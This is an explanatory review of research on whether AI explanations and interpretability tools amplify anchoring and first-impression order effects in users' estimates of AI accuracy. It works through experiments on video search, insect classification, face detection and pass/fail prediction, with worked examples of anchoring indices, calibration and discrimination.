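# How explanations and interpretability tools can anchor users and distort their estimates of AI capability

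## What anchoring is and how estimates of an AI system are measured

People who work with an AI system estimate what it can do, and they base much of that estimate on what the screen shows beside the system's answers. Ruth, for example, is a nurse at a skin clinic who is trying out a program that classifies photographs of moles. She uploads a photograph, and the program returns the word "benign" and a copy of the photograph with a red patch over one dark edge of the mole. The patch is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that counted most towards the prediction, and here it lies roughly where a dermatologist would look. Ruth will not learn for weeks whether the answer was right, but she has to decide how good the program is before she sees her next patient.

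The heatmap is an explanation, meaning anything that appears with an AI output to show why the system produced it. Explanations could affect Ruth's estimate in several ways that are easy to confuse, and each needs separate evidence. They could strengthen anchoring, the pull of an initial value or judgement on later estimates beyond what its evidence warrants. They could fail to remove an existing anchor. They could also raise or lower her estimate without involving an anchor.

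### Anchoring

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45 among those who saw it land on 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

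A replication of anchoring across 36 samples found stronger effects on factual questions than the original work had, but results for what people will pay for goods have been less consistent, according to Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, who considered a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Judges given the higher demand imposed sentences almost 8 months longer, although the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. In the studies Mussweiler and colleagues review, warning people about anchoring beforehand does not reduce it either.

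To compare anchors across questions, researchers need a common scale. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), first collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, then set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. The anchoring index that researchers take from this work divides the movement in the estimates by the distance between the anchors:

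index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman also asked about the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. Yoon and colleagues report that the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or 0.62. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* describes a variant that compares each anchored group with an unanchored one, which shows whether the high or the low anchor has the larger effect.

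The index does not show whether moving towards the anchor was a mistake. Ruth should ignore a random number, but if she reads that the program was right on 90 percent of cases in a good trial, she should move her estimate towards 90. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which tests language models rather than people, separates the two cases by presenting the same numbers once as the output of a random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. It then subtracts the index for the random numbers from the index for the reference source. Studies of people need the same care, because most anchors that users of AI systems encounter carry some information.

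The cause of anchoring is less settled than its existence. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough.

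That account doesn't explain anchoring well when the anchor is itself a believable answer, because people then have no reason to adjust. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed instead that the comparison question brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts are still the easiest to recall when people make their estimate. On this view, when Ruth wonders whether the program is right 90 percent of the time, she thinks of the moles it got right. They tested the idea on 32 students with questions about two landmarks, such as whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres (high anchor) or 25 metres (low anchor). Some students then estimated its height and others its width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same and by 0.24 when it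 changed. If the number alone produced the effect, changing the dimension should not have mattered.

Later experiments have cast doubt on both accounts. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor, but found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. The test is not conclusive, because people with a time limit in the first study finished in less than half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. Harris and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for selective recall in five experiments. So an experiment that finds anchoring in Ruth's estimates would show how large the effect is, but not which mental process caused it.

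Some other biases produce similar errors. An order effect is a difference in judgement caused only by the sequence in which people see the same evidence. For example, Ruth and her colleague Omar might review the same twenty cases but reach different estimates of the program because Ruth saw its five mistakes first and Omar saw them last. Confirmation bias is giving more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes, as Ruth would if she took a sensible heatmap as proof of skill and dismissed a strange one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It affects how users judge a particular answer, while anchoring, in the sense used here, affects their estimate of the whole system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, treats the weight users gave to that advice as a proxy for both automation bias and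 anchoring, which is open to dispute.

### Kinds of explanation

Ruth's heatmap is an example of highlighted regions, which mark the parts of an image that drove a prediction. For data in rows and columns, the usual equivalent is a set of feature scores. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) used a common method called SHAP to show people how much each characteristic of a used car raised or lowered its predicted price relative to the average prediction for that class of car. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give a written rationale, which is a few sentences of reasons for the answer. Many also write intermediate text before the answer, called a reasoning trace, which users may see in full, in summary or not at all.

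Interpretability tools are software that shows how a model works internally or which inputs influence its output. Their users are mostly data scientists and researchers, who may look at the same feature scores for thousands of predictions at once.

Any of these can be more or less faithful, that is, closer to or further from the process that produced the output. Ruth cannot tell from the screen how faithful an explanation is, because a red patch in a medically sensible place looks the same whether the pixels under it determined the output or barely affected it.

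### Measuring what a user thinks a system can do

The simplest way to measure a user's estimate of an AI system is to ask how many cases out of 100 it gets right. The answer is the user's perceived accuracy. Choosing the true figure to compare it with is harder. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users of a skin-cancer system were told its overall accuracy at the start and then worked through a set of cases on which it performed at a particular level. A user who answers 80 might be repeating the stated figure or estimating from the cases, and if the two figures differ, she can be right about one and wrong about the other. The choice of cases matters even more for systems that do many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they do well on some difficult tasks and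 fail on simpler ones, so accuracy on one kind of task is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Researchers can also ask users to predict what the system will do. This comes closer to testing a user's mental model, which is their understanding of what the system does well, what it does badly and why. Ruth might correctly say 70 percent without knowing that the program fails on dark skin, and asking her to predict its output on particular photographs would expose that gap. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) treats helping users anticipate a system's behaviour as a central purpose of explanations. With language models, researchers often ask users how the model would answer an altered version of a question it has already answered. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how far such predictions lean towards the model's original answer, before and after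 users see its explanation.

Confidence ratings measure users' estimates of an AI system one case at a time. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that an AI partner has just picked the piece they meant. They separately rate how confident the partner sounds, since a person can find an answer confident without believing it. They also say whether they would next accept the choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or a check, or give a more specific instruction.

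Researchers observe reliance in users' behaviour. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) describes a common measure of overreliance, which counts how often users agree with wrong answers.

Reliance is only an indirect sign of what users think of a system, because it also depends on what they think of themselves. Suppose Ruth and Omar both believe a program is right 70 percent of the time. Ruth thinks she is right 50 percent of the time and accepts nearly all of its answers, while Omar thinks he is right 90 percent of the time and overrules it whenever they disagree. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. Measured reliance can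 also change without any change in the user's estimate of the system, because of time pressure, the seriousness of a mistake, or how often the user would have reached the same answer alone.

How people use an AI may not show how capable they think it is. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 percent when they could see an AI's answer. They had read that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they could have expected to do far better by copying it. They may have doubted that figure, or believed it but trusted their own answers more on these particular questions. The accuracy scores are consistent with both possibilities. With explanations, accuracy was 48.8 percent, even though participants' confidence had risen. Trust ratings do not settle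 the matter either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, points out that users can report high trust in a system that agrees with them without relying on it appropriately.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the mole program is right on 70 of 100 cases. If Ruth expects it to be right on 90, she overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Calibration is the match between how often a user expects the system to be right and how often it is right, so Ruth's calibration is poor.

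Now suppose two colleagues' average estimates are both exactly correct. Omar rates each of the program's 100 answers as 70 percent likely to be right. Lena gives 90 percent to sixty of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 percent to the other forty, of which 16 are right. Her average is also 70 percent, and both of them are well calibrated. But Omar's ratings can't help him find errors, while the answers Lena rated low include 24 of the program's 30 mistakes. Lena has better discrimination, which is a user's ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

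*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* uses a common score for discrimination, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Omar scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and Lena scores 0.79. If an anchor added 10 points to each of Lena's ratings, her average would rise to 80 and her calibration would worsen, but her AUC would still be 0.79 because the order of her ratings would not change. A study that measures only discrimination could therefore miss an anchoring effect. Omar and Lena would look the same, however, if a study collected only an overall percentage from each of them.

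*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same split in AI models. On some datasets, a model's stated confidence was about right on average but much the same for its correct and incorrect predictions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

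### Testing whether explanations amplify an anchor

Amplification means a larger anchoring effect among people who see explanations than among people who do not. To test for it an experiment needs four groups: a high and a low anchor, each with and without explanations. The quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

amplification = (high − low, with explanations) − (high − low, without explanations)

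Strack and Mussweiler's study had this form, but it tested a change of dimension instead of explanations. The change reduced the anchoring effect from 1.75 to 0.24 standard deviations, a difference of −1.51.

Some nurses might first consider whether the mole program is right more or less than 50 percent of the time, and others might consider the same question with 90 percent. All then see the same cases and estimate how often it is right. The first row of the table gives invented medians for nurses who see no heatmaps. Each later row gives a different result that nurses with heatmaps might produce.

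| Result | Low anchor (50) | High anchor (90) | Gap | Index | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 64 | 76 | 12 | 0.30 | – |
| Heatmaps strengthen the anchor | 62 | 82 | 20 | 0.50 | +8 |
| Heatmaps raise every estimate, anchor intact | 69 | 81 | 12 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Heatmaps weaken the anchor | 68 | 72 | 4 | 0.10 | −8 |

The heatmaps raised both groups' estimates of the program by 5 points but did not remove the anchor's effect. The third row could mislead a researcher who looked only at the high-anchor nurses, whose estimates rose from 76 to 81 with heatmaps. That researcher might conclude that the heatmaps had strengthened the anchor, but the low-anchor nurses' estimates also rose, away from their anchor.

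Even with all four groups, explanations can make the anchor seem to have weakened by pushing everyone's estimate close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found a comparable distortion at the other end of the scale. High anchors moved estimates more than low ones did, probably because the quantities could not fall below zero. A small study can also miss real amplification, because with groups of equal size and spread, the standard error of the double difference is about 1.4 times that of a single gap.

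Haag and colleagues' experiments with used cars show how hard it is in practice to distinguish explanations that fail to remove an anchor from explanations that strengthen it. In one experiment, every participant saw the seller's asking price and then estimated the fair market price. On fairly priced cars, people who also saw feature scores gave estimates about €714 closer to the asking price than people with no aid, with a standard error of about €851. The paper concludes that feature scores alone do not reduce anchoring, and nothing in the data suggests that they do. But with a standard error that large, the scores could have strengthened or weakened anchoring by a fair amount, and there was no unanchored group for comparison. The experiment is evidence that explanations can fail to remove an anchor, but it provides very little evidence about whether they amplify one, and participants were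 judging cars rather than the AI.

Explanations can also change people's estimates when no one has supplied an anchor. *Perceived System Predictability* cites earlier work on image classification in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw plausible ones.

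## First impressions of a video-search system, with and without explanations

Most people who start using an AI system can anchor only on what it does in the first few minutes, not on a number. Someone who sees its mistakes early may end up with a lower opinion of it than someone who sees them late. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested whether this happens and whether explanations change it. They used the four groups needed to test for amplification, pairing a good or bad start (in place of a high or low number) with explanations or no explanations. They call the result anchoring bias, but strictly they measured an order effect, because nobody saw an anchoring value and both sequences contained the same tasks.

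### The tool and the task

The system searched cooking videos. Users chose an action, an object and a location from three menus (such as "wash", "carrot" and "sink"), and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. An image-recognition network labelled each frame, making many mistakes, and a probabilistic model then cleaned up the labels based on how activities follow one another. The researchers had trained the system on 30 videos and 35 labels. The experiment used a working system that made its own mistakes, whereas many experiments of this kind use invented outputs.

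Clicking on a video opened a player that showed the query and whether the system had found it. About half of the participants saw only this, while the others also saw three explanation elements. Markers under the progress bar showed which segments had contributed most to the answer. When the user clicked on a segment, one panel listed the three combinations of action, object and location that the model rated most probable there, and another showed its confidence in each individual action, object and location. Someone who searched for a pineapple and got a wrong match could open the segment and perhaps find that the system had labelled another fruit as a pineapple.

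The two versions also differed in the thumbnails shown in the list of results. Participants with explanations saw the most relevant frame of each video, while the others saw the middle frame. A relevant frame is itself a hint about what the system detected, so some of any difference between the groups could come from the thumbnails.

Participants played inspectors whom a fictional restaurant owner had asked to check 30 videos, a week of kitchen footage, against a list of policies such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They answered yes or no for each policy, usually after several searches. Four policies involved things the system recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it confused or missed, such as pineapples. A ninth policy, placed in the middle of the list as an attention check, was that employees wash their hands as soon as they enter the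 kitchen. This would sound right to anyone who hadn't watched the videos.

The list began with the four strength policies for some participants and the four weakness policies for others. Participants could go in any order, but people in pilot tests had started at the top and worked down. Six of the 116 students failed the attention check. Of the remaining 110, 54 had explanations (28 with strengths first, 26 with weaknesses first) and 56 did not (29 and 27).

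Afterwards, the participants estimated how accurately the system detected particular items, from 0 to 100 percent, and rated their confidence in each estimate as high or low. They then predicted whether the system would match each of 12 video frames to a given query, again with high or low confidence.

### What the order of the policies changed

People who saw the system's strengths first got more of the policies wrong (F = 6.55). The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, and in an experiment of this size a value above about 3.9 is significant at the 5 percent level. People who saw its weaknesses first gave lower estimates for the items the system detected well (F = 6.24) and were less confident in those estimates (F = 3.94). Given groups of 57 and 53 people, the differences in errors and in estimates are each about half a standard deviation.

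Participants gave all their estimates at the end, when the weakness-first group had just finished four policies on which the system did well. If recent experience had counted most (a recency effect), this group should have thought highly of those strengths. It underestimated them, which is a primacy effect, where early information gets more weight.

Order had no detectable effect on estimates for the items the system detected badly. Nourani and colleagues suspect this was because of the search tool's design. Wrong matches were easy to spot because the list of matches was usually short. But when the system missed a pineapple, the video went into the much longer list of non-matches, where few people would have looked. Many of the system's failures may therefore have gone unnoticed in both groups.

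### What the explanations changed

Explanations had no significant effect on how many policies people got wrong, how long they took, or how accurate they estimated the system to be. The null result for predictions is the most precise. People with explanations predicted 59.9 percent of the frames correctly and people without them 60.1 percent, or about 7.2 of 12 frames in both groups. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so explanations are unlikely to have helped or hurt people by even one frame on average.

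People who saw explanations marked more of their predictions as high-confidence than people who didn't (F = 4.12), although their predictions were no better. They also felt they understood the system better, but the test showed no sign that they did.

Confidence was the only measure on which the paper reports an interaction between explanations and order (F = 5.20). Without explanations, the strengths-first group was more confident than the weakness-first group. With explanations, that gap was no longer significant, because the weakness-first group was more confident than it was without them. The F value and the group sizes imply that the gap between orders was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller with explanations than without. So the only significant result from the amplification test was that explanations weakened the effect of order.

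Explanations closed the confidence gap by making the weakness-first group more confident. This was not necessarily an improvement, because that group's predictions were as poor as everyone else's. If the strengths-first group was already overconfident, explanations made the weakness-first group overconfident too. Participants were also rating their confidence in their own predictions, which differs from estimating what the system can do.

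The experiment found no sign that explanations amplified the order effects on task errors or perceived accuracy, but it could easily have missed such an amplification. With 26 to 29 people in each group, the difference between the order effects with and without explanations has a standard error of about 0.38 standard deviations, so only an amplification of about 0.75 or more would have reached significance. The order effects themselves were about 0.5. If explanations had doubled them, the experiment would have had roughly a one in four chance of detecting it, and it would also have had little chance of detecting a halving. Nourani and colleagues conclude that explanations alone cannot solve the bias from first impressions. Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with explanations partly reducing the bias.

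### The case for automation bias

The paper's broader explanation is that people who first saw the system do well relied on it too much, which caused the extra errors, while people who first saw it do badly relied on themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's discussion section suggests.

One piece of support is that people who saw the system's strengths first used the explanations more and, according to the discussion section, found them more helpful. The results section reports an effect of order on usage only (F = 4.76). That effect is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats three ratings from each of the 54 people with explanations as if they came from 162 different people. Heavier use of explanations also can't account for errors among the people who had none, and the paper reports no evidence that order mattered less to them.

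The experiment did not measure overreliance directly. Participants who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes over the whole list, but fatigue could also explain this. They reached the policies that exposed the system's weaknesses at the end of a session of about 20 minutes, while the other group started with them. A breakdown of errors by policy would help only a little, because overreliance and fatigue both predict extra errors on the weakness policies. A better test would end both lists with the same few neutral policies.

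Participants also predicted the system better than the paper's discussion suggests. Their average scores were close to 60 percent, which with 110 people is far above what coin-flipping would produce, so they had learned a little about the system. The discussion describes their predictions as "around 50%", similar to guessing, and infers from this that they were overconfident. But since they could only rate their confidence as "high" or "low", nobody can say what success rate would have justified a "high".

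The significant results are all modest. The analysis includes 27 tests, covering the effects of order, explanations and their interaction on each of nine main measures. One or two of these tests should be significant by chance, and none of the results remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the significant results, because several point the same way, but it could explain any single one.

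People with explanations also ran fewer searches per policy (F = 4.94). In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), a journal version of the study with the same 110 participants, Nourani, Roy and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that explanations let people reach the same accuracy with less work. People might equally have stopped checking sooner because they felt they understood. The similar error rates favour the first interpretation, at least for this task.

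Nourani, Hashky and Ragan used the same tool in a larger experiment, reported in *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (2024), and analysed data from 376 participants. They sorted people into profiles by personality, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, and report that people with different profiles can respond differently to the same good or bad start. An average may therefore hide an order effect that is large in some groups and absent in others. Every participant had explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations amplify the order effect.

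### Why early evidence might count for more

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is the standard account of order effects in psychology. In the model, people hold a current belief and adjust it as each piece of evidence arrives:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point)

A person's existing belief acts as an anchor when they adjust to new evidence, which is one reason researchers often use "anchoring" and "order effect" interchangeably. Bad news changes a high opinion more than a low one, and the reverse is true of good news.

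Suppose Ruth and Omar rate the mole program's ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and both start at 0.5. A right answer counts as +1 and a mistake as −1, with a reference point of 0. The weight on a mistake is a sensitivity times the old belief, and the weight on a right answer is the same sensitivity times 1 minus the old belief. Ruth sees a mistake and then a right answer, and Omar sees them in the opposite order.

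| Sensitivity to the later case | Ruth after a mistake | Ruth at the end | Omar after a right answer | Omar at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, same as for the earlier case | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.1, because attention has faded | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

If people stay equally sensitive to each new case, the later case has more influence, so Ruth, who saw the mistake first, ends up with the higher opinion. This effect is called recency. If their attention fades, the earlier case has more influence and Omar ends up with the higher opinion, which is called primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people update after each item in a short series, and primacy when they make a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items. A long series should push people towards primacy whether they update after each item or judge once at the end, because new items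 have less effect as the series goes on.

The cooking experiment fits this model well enough, since it had many searches and a single set of estimates at the end. Nourani and colleagues also cite work by Kim, Yang and Zhang in which early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while late errors did so only temporarily. But a model that allows both primacy and recency is easy to fit to results after the fact, and this one has no term for explanations. It is compatible with explanations weakening primacy, which they could do by keeping people attentive to later cases, or strengthening it by making the early cases more vivid.

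### Experts and novices

Evidence can change a person's belief only if they recognise it as evidence. An earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, shows how important this is. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a heatmap, supposedly from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correctly labelled photographs first, and others saw all the wrongly labelled ones first. An entomologist had made the heatmaps by marking the regions she would use herself, so they looked expert even when the label was wrong.

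About half of the 111 people in the analysis had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The rest were students, mostly from computing, with little or no knowledge of the subject. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs and estimated the system's accuracy at the end.

Order had a large effect on the people with training. Those who saw the wrong labels first reported lower average trust than every other group, and gave lower estimates of accuracy than trained people who saw the right labels first. The people who saw the right labels first had just seen 21 mistakes in a row when they made their estimates, so this is another primacy effect, one that held against strong recent evidence. They did adjust somewhat, and 21 of the 28 wrote that their trust had fallen during the session. Among the 27 who started with mistakes, only 8 wrote that their trust had risen,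 and 11 expressed strong distrust throughout. One of them noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but had already given up on it.

Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders. They could not tell many of the wrong labels from the right ones, so the two sequences looked much alike to them, and the result does not show that novices are immune to first impressions. Nourani and colleagues make the same point. The students in the cooking experiment had no special training either, but they could see for themselves whether a video contained a carrot, and they did show an order effect. The instructions told participants to consult the heatmap when they did not recognise an animal. This may have added to the novices' high opinion of the system, but everyone had heatmaps, so there was no comparison group to test whether it did.

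### When users correct the system

Participants in both of these experiments judged the system's output but could not change it. Users who can correct a system spend more time on its mistakes, which might alter what they remember. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) examined this in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, using 153 people and a simulated system that drew boxes around human faces. Everyone reviewed three rounds of 30 images and said whether each result was right. One group also had to fix the boxes and believed the system would learn from the corrections between rounds.

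The system made 18 mistakes out of 90 for every participant, but their timing differed. Accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent for some participants, fell from 90 to 70 for others and stayed at 80 for the rest. Those in the improving condition were much more likely than the others to say that the system had got better, but the timing of the mistakes had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the system at the end. People who fixed the boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy (F = 6.99) and reported less trust (F = 7.61), even when the system appeared to improve in response. Honeycutt and colleagues think that the effort of correcting a mistake made it more memorable.

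Later experiments by the same researchers make that result less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* repeats the face task at a constant 80 percent accuracy, using two groups from the 2020 experiment and two new ones. Correcting the boxes no longer had a significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust, although according to the abstract it lowered both. People who made corrections did judge the system's change over the session more harshly, and whether they believed the system was learning made no difference.

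Perceived accuracy drifted even when real accuracy did not, and this is the more useful finding for the study of first impressions. In the face task, perceived accuracy fell between the first round and the third. It rose in two experiments on text, where a classifier sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had counted most. The rise was large when every participant saw the passages in the same sequence, and much smaller when the researchers varied the sequence. The participants had also changed, from paid online workers to computing students, so the sequence may not explain all of the difference. A researcher who tracks one group through one fixed sequence could easily mistake this kind of drift for the lasting effect of a good or bad start. Comparing two opposite sequences, as in the cooking and insect experiments, avoids the problem, provided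 the drift is similar in both.

### Larger studies with smaller effects

The most direct challenge to the cooking experiment is *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), which reports two studies with 713 people in total. The studies concern a method of improving AI models in which users correct the model's explanations as well as its answers. For example, a doctor might tell an X-ray classifier to ignore a label in the corner of the scan. If the order in which users see the model's mistakes distorts their corrections, the model learns from bad feedback.

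Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, and a box that supposedly showed which part of the image had led the model to detect a face. The model was fictitious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured how much each participant's final box overlapped with the real face, and how much it overlapped with the model's box, to gauge agreement with the model.

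The first study, with 359 people, varied when the model made its errors during a session of 40 images. The model placed 60 percent of the boxes correctly overall in each of three groups. Its accuracy rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed at 60 for the third. Participants placed their own boxes about equally well in all three groups, with average overlaps of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75.

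The groups differed slightly in how much they agreed with the model, but only on difficult images with a wrong box. On those images, the overlap with the model's box averaged 0.19 in the rising group and 0.24 in the other two. So people who saw many mistakes early were slightly less likely to go along with a wrong box when they could not see the face clearly. On easy images, the average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, which left little room for a difference. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would still have averaged 0.125.

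Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect. As in the cooking experiment, order is confounded with time. The rising group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, while the falling group saw 12 of its 16 in the second half, when people had more practice and might also have been more inclined to click and move on.

The second study, with 354 people, tested whether the model's accuracy in one session affected how much people agreed with it in the next. In the first session, the model was right on 40, 60 or 80 percent of images, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds and were led to believe that the model was learning from users' feedback during the wait. In the second session, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the model was right on 60 percent of them. Agreement with the model in the first session ranged from 0.42 in the group with the worst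 model to 0.70 in the group with the best. In the second session it was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the model's earlier accuracy had no significant effect. People may have set their first impression aside because they thought they were using a new version of the model.

Ratings of the model differed little between groups in both studies. Participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale about their confidence in the model, its predictability, its reliability and whether it could outperform a novice. After the first study, the averages were 3.06 in the rising group, 3.11 in the constant group and 3.13 in the falling group. Based on the reported spread, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the rising and falling groups extends to at most about a third of a standard deviation, so an effect as large as the one on accuracy estimates in the cooking experiment would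 have shown up.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions do, because they gave people very different first impressions of very different tasks.

| Experiment | Early against late performance | What participants did | Effect of order on the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, insects | All right then all wrong, or the reverse | Rated each label and heatmap | Large for trained people, none detected for novices |
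| Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos | Reliable items then unreliable ones, or the reverse | Chose their own searches | About half a standard deviation, on the system's strengths only |
| Pesenti and colleagues, first study | 40% then 80%, or the reverse | Confirmed or moved each box | None detected in ratings |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces | 70% rising to 90%, or the reverse | Judged each result, and in one group fixed it | None detected in trust |

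Extreme starts had a lasting effect, while starts that were merely worse than what followed had little or none. The weaker contrasts are more realistic, because a user of a real system is more likely to meet mixed results than 21 mistakes in a row. But the failures of real systems often cluster by subject, as they did with the pineapples, so someone who happens to begin with a subject the system handles badly could have a very bad start.

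The tasks also required different kinds of thinking. To check a kitchen policy, participants had to decide what to search for, how many videos to watch and when to believe the tool, and an early impression could influence each of those choices. It could also change the evidence they saw, since a sceptical user opens more videos. In the blurred-face task, every participant in a group saw the same images in the same order and dealt with each in six seconds, without needing to work out what the model was good at. They could usually find the face regardless of how the model had performed on earlier images.

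Pesenti and colleagues asked for trust ratings but never for a percentage, and Honeycutt and colleagues asked for a percentage after each round but not for the whole session. Neither study tested for the cooking experiment's finding, a lower estimate of how well the system did particular things it was good at. Their null results are good evidence that order matters little to trust in a simple, repetitive task, but weaker evidence about where users think a complicated system is reliable.

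The Pesenti studies, though large, cannot show whether explanations amplify first impressions, because every participant saw the boxes, which were the explanations. Order may have mattered little because it matters little in this task, or because the boxes kept people's attention on each new case and so protected them from their first impressions. A group without boxes could separate the two possibilities, but the task was to correct the boxes, so it could not be done without them.

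## Stated accuracy and AI answers as anchors

Some users learn a system's stated accuracy before they see any of its answers. If the makers of Ruth's mole program advertise it as 85 percent accurate, that figure can anchor her estimate of the program. Each answer the program gives can also anchor her judgement of the mole in front of her. Many experiments record only how often people go along with an AI's answers, so they can't separate the two kinds of anchoring from each other or from sensible reliance on a source that is usually right.

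### More time to disagree

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treated the AI's answer as the anchor and tested whether extra time helps people move away from it, as the insufficient-adjustment account predicts. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students, making a prediction for each before seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction.

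To induce anchoring, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and picked practice cases to match. Its actual accuracy was 70.8 percent on the full training data and 66.5 percent on the test data. In the main part, participants judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction already on the screen. For eight of these, called "probe trials", the researchers chose medium-difficulty cases that the AI had got right and reversed its answer, so someone who had learned the task would have had reason to disagree. With the reversals, the displayed answers were right in only 21 of the 36 cases, or 58.3 percent.

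Each participant worked through four blocks in random order, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They disagreed with the reversed answers 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI on the other 28 cases about 10 percent of the time, however long they had, although it was also wrong on seven of those.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time reduces anchoring, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the trend spans a rise of 1.5 to 27 percentage points between 10 and 25 seconds. People would probably catch more wrong answers with more time even if the AI's prediction didn't influence them, because 25 seconds is enough to read all ten facts about a student and 10 seconds may not be. To separate this effect from a reduction in anchoring, the experiment needed people working without the AI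 at each time limit. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time with ordinary numerical anchors, which is another reason for caution.

### More time where the AI is unsure

Extra time is wasted, or even harmful, if it leads people to reject right answers. The second experiment started from this trade-off:

accuracy = P(agree when AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(disagree when AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong)

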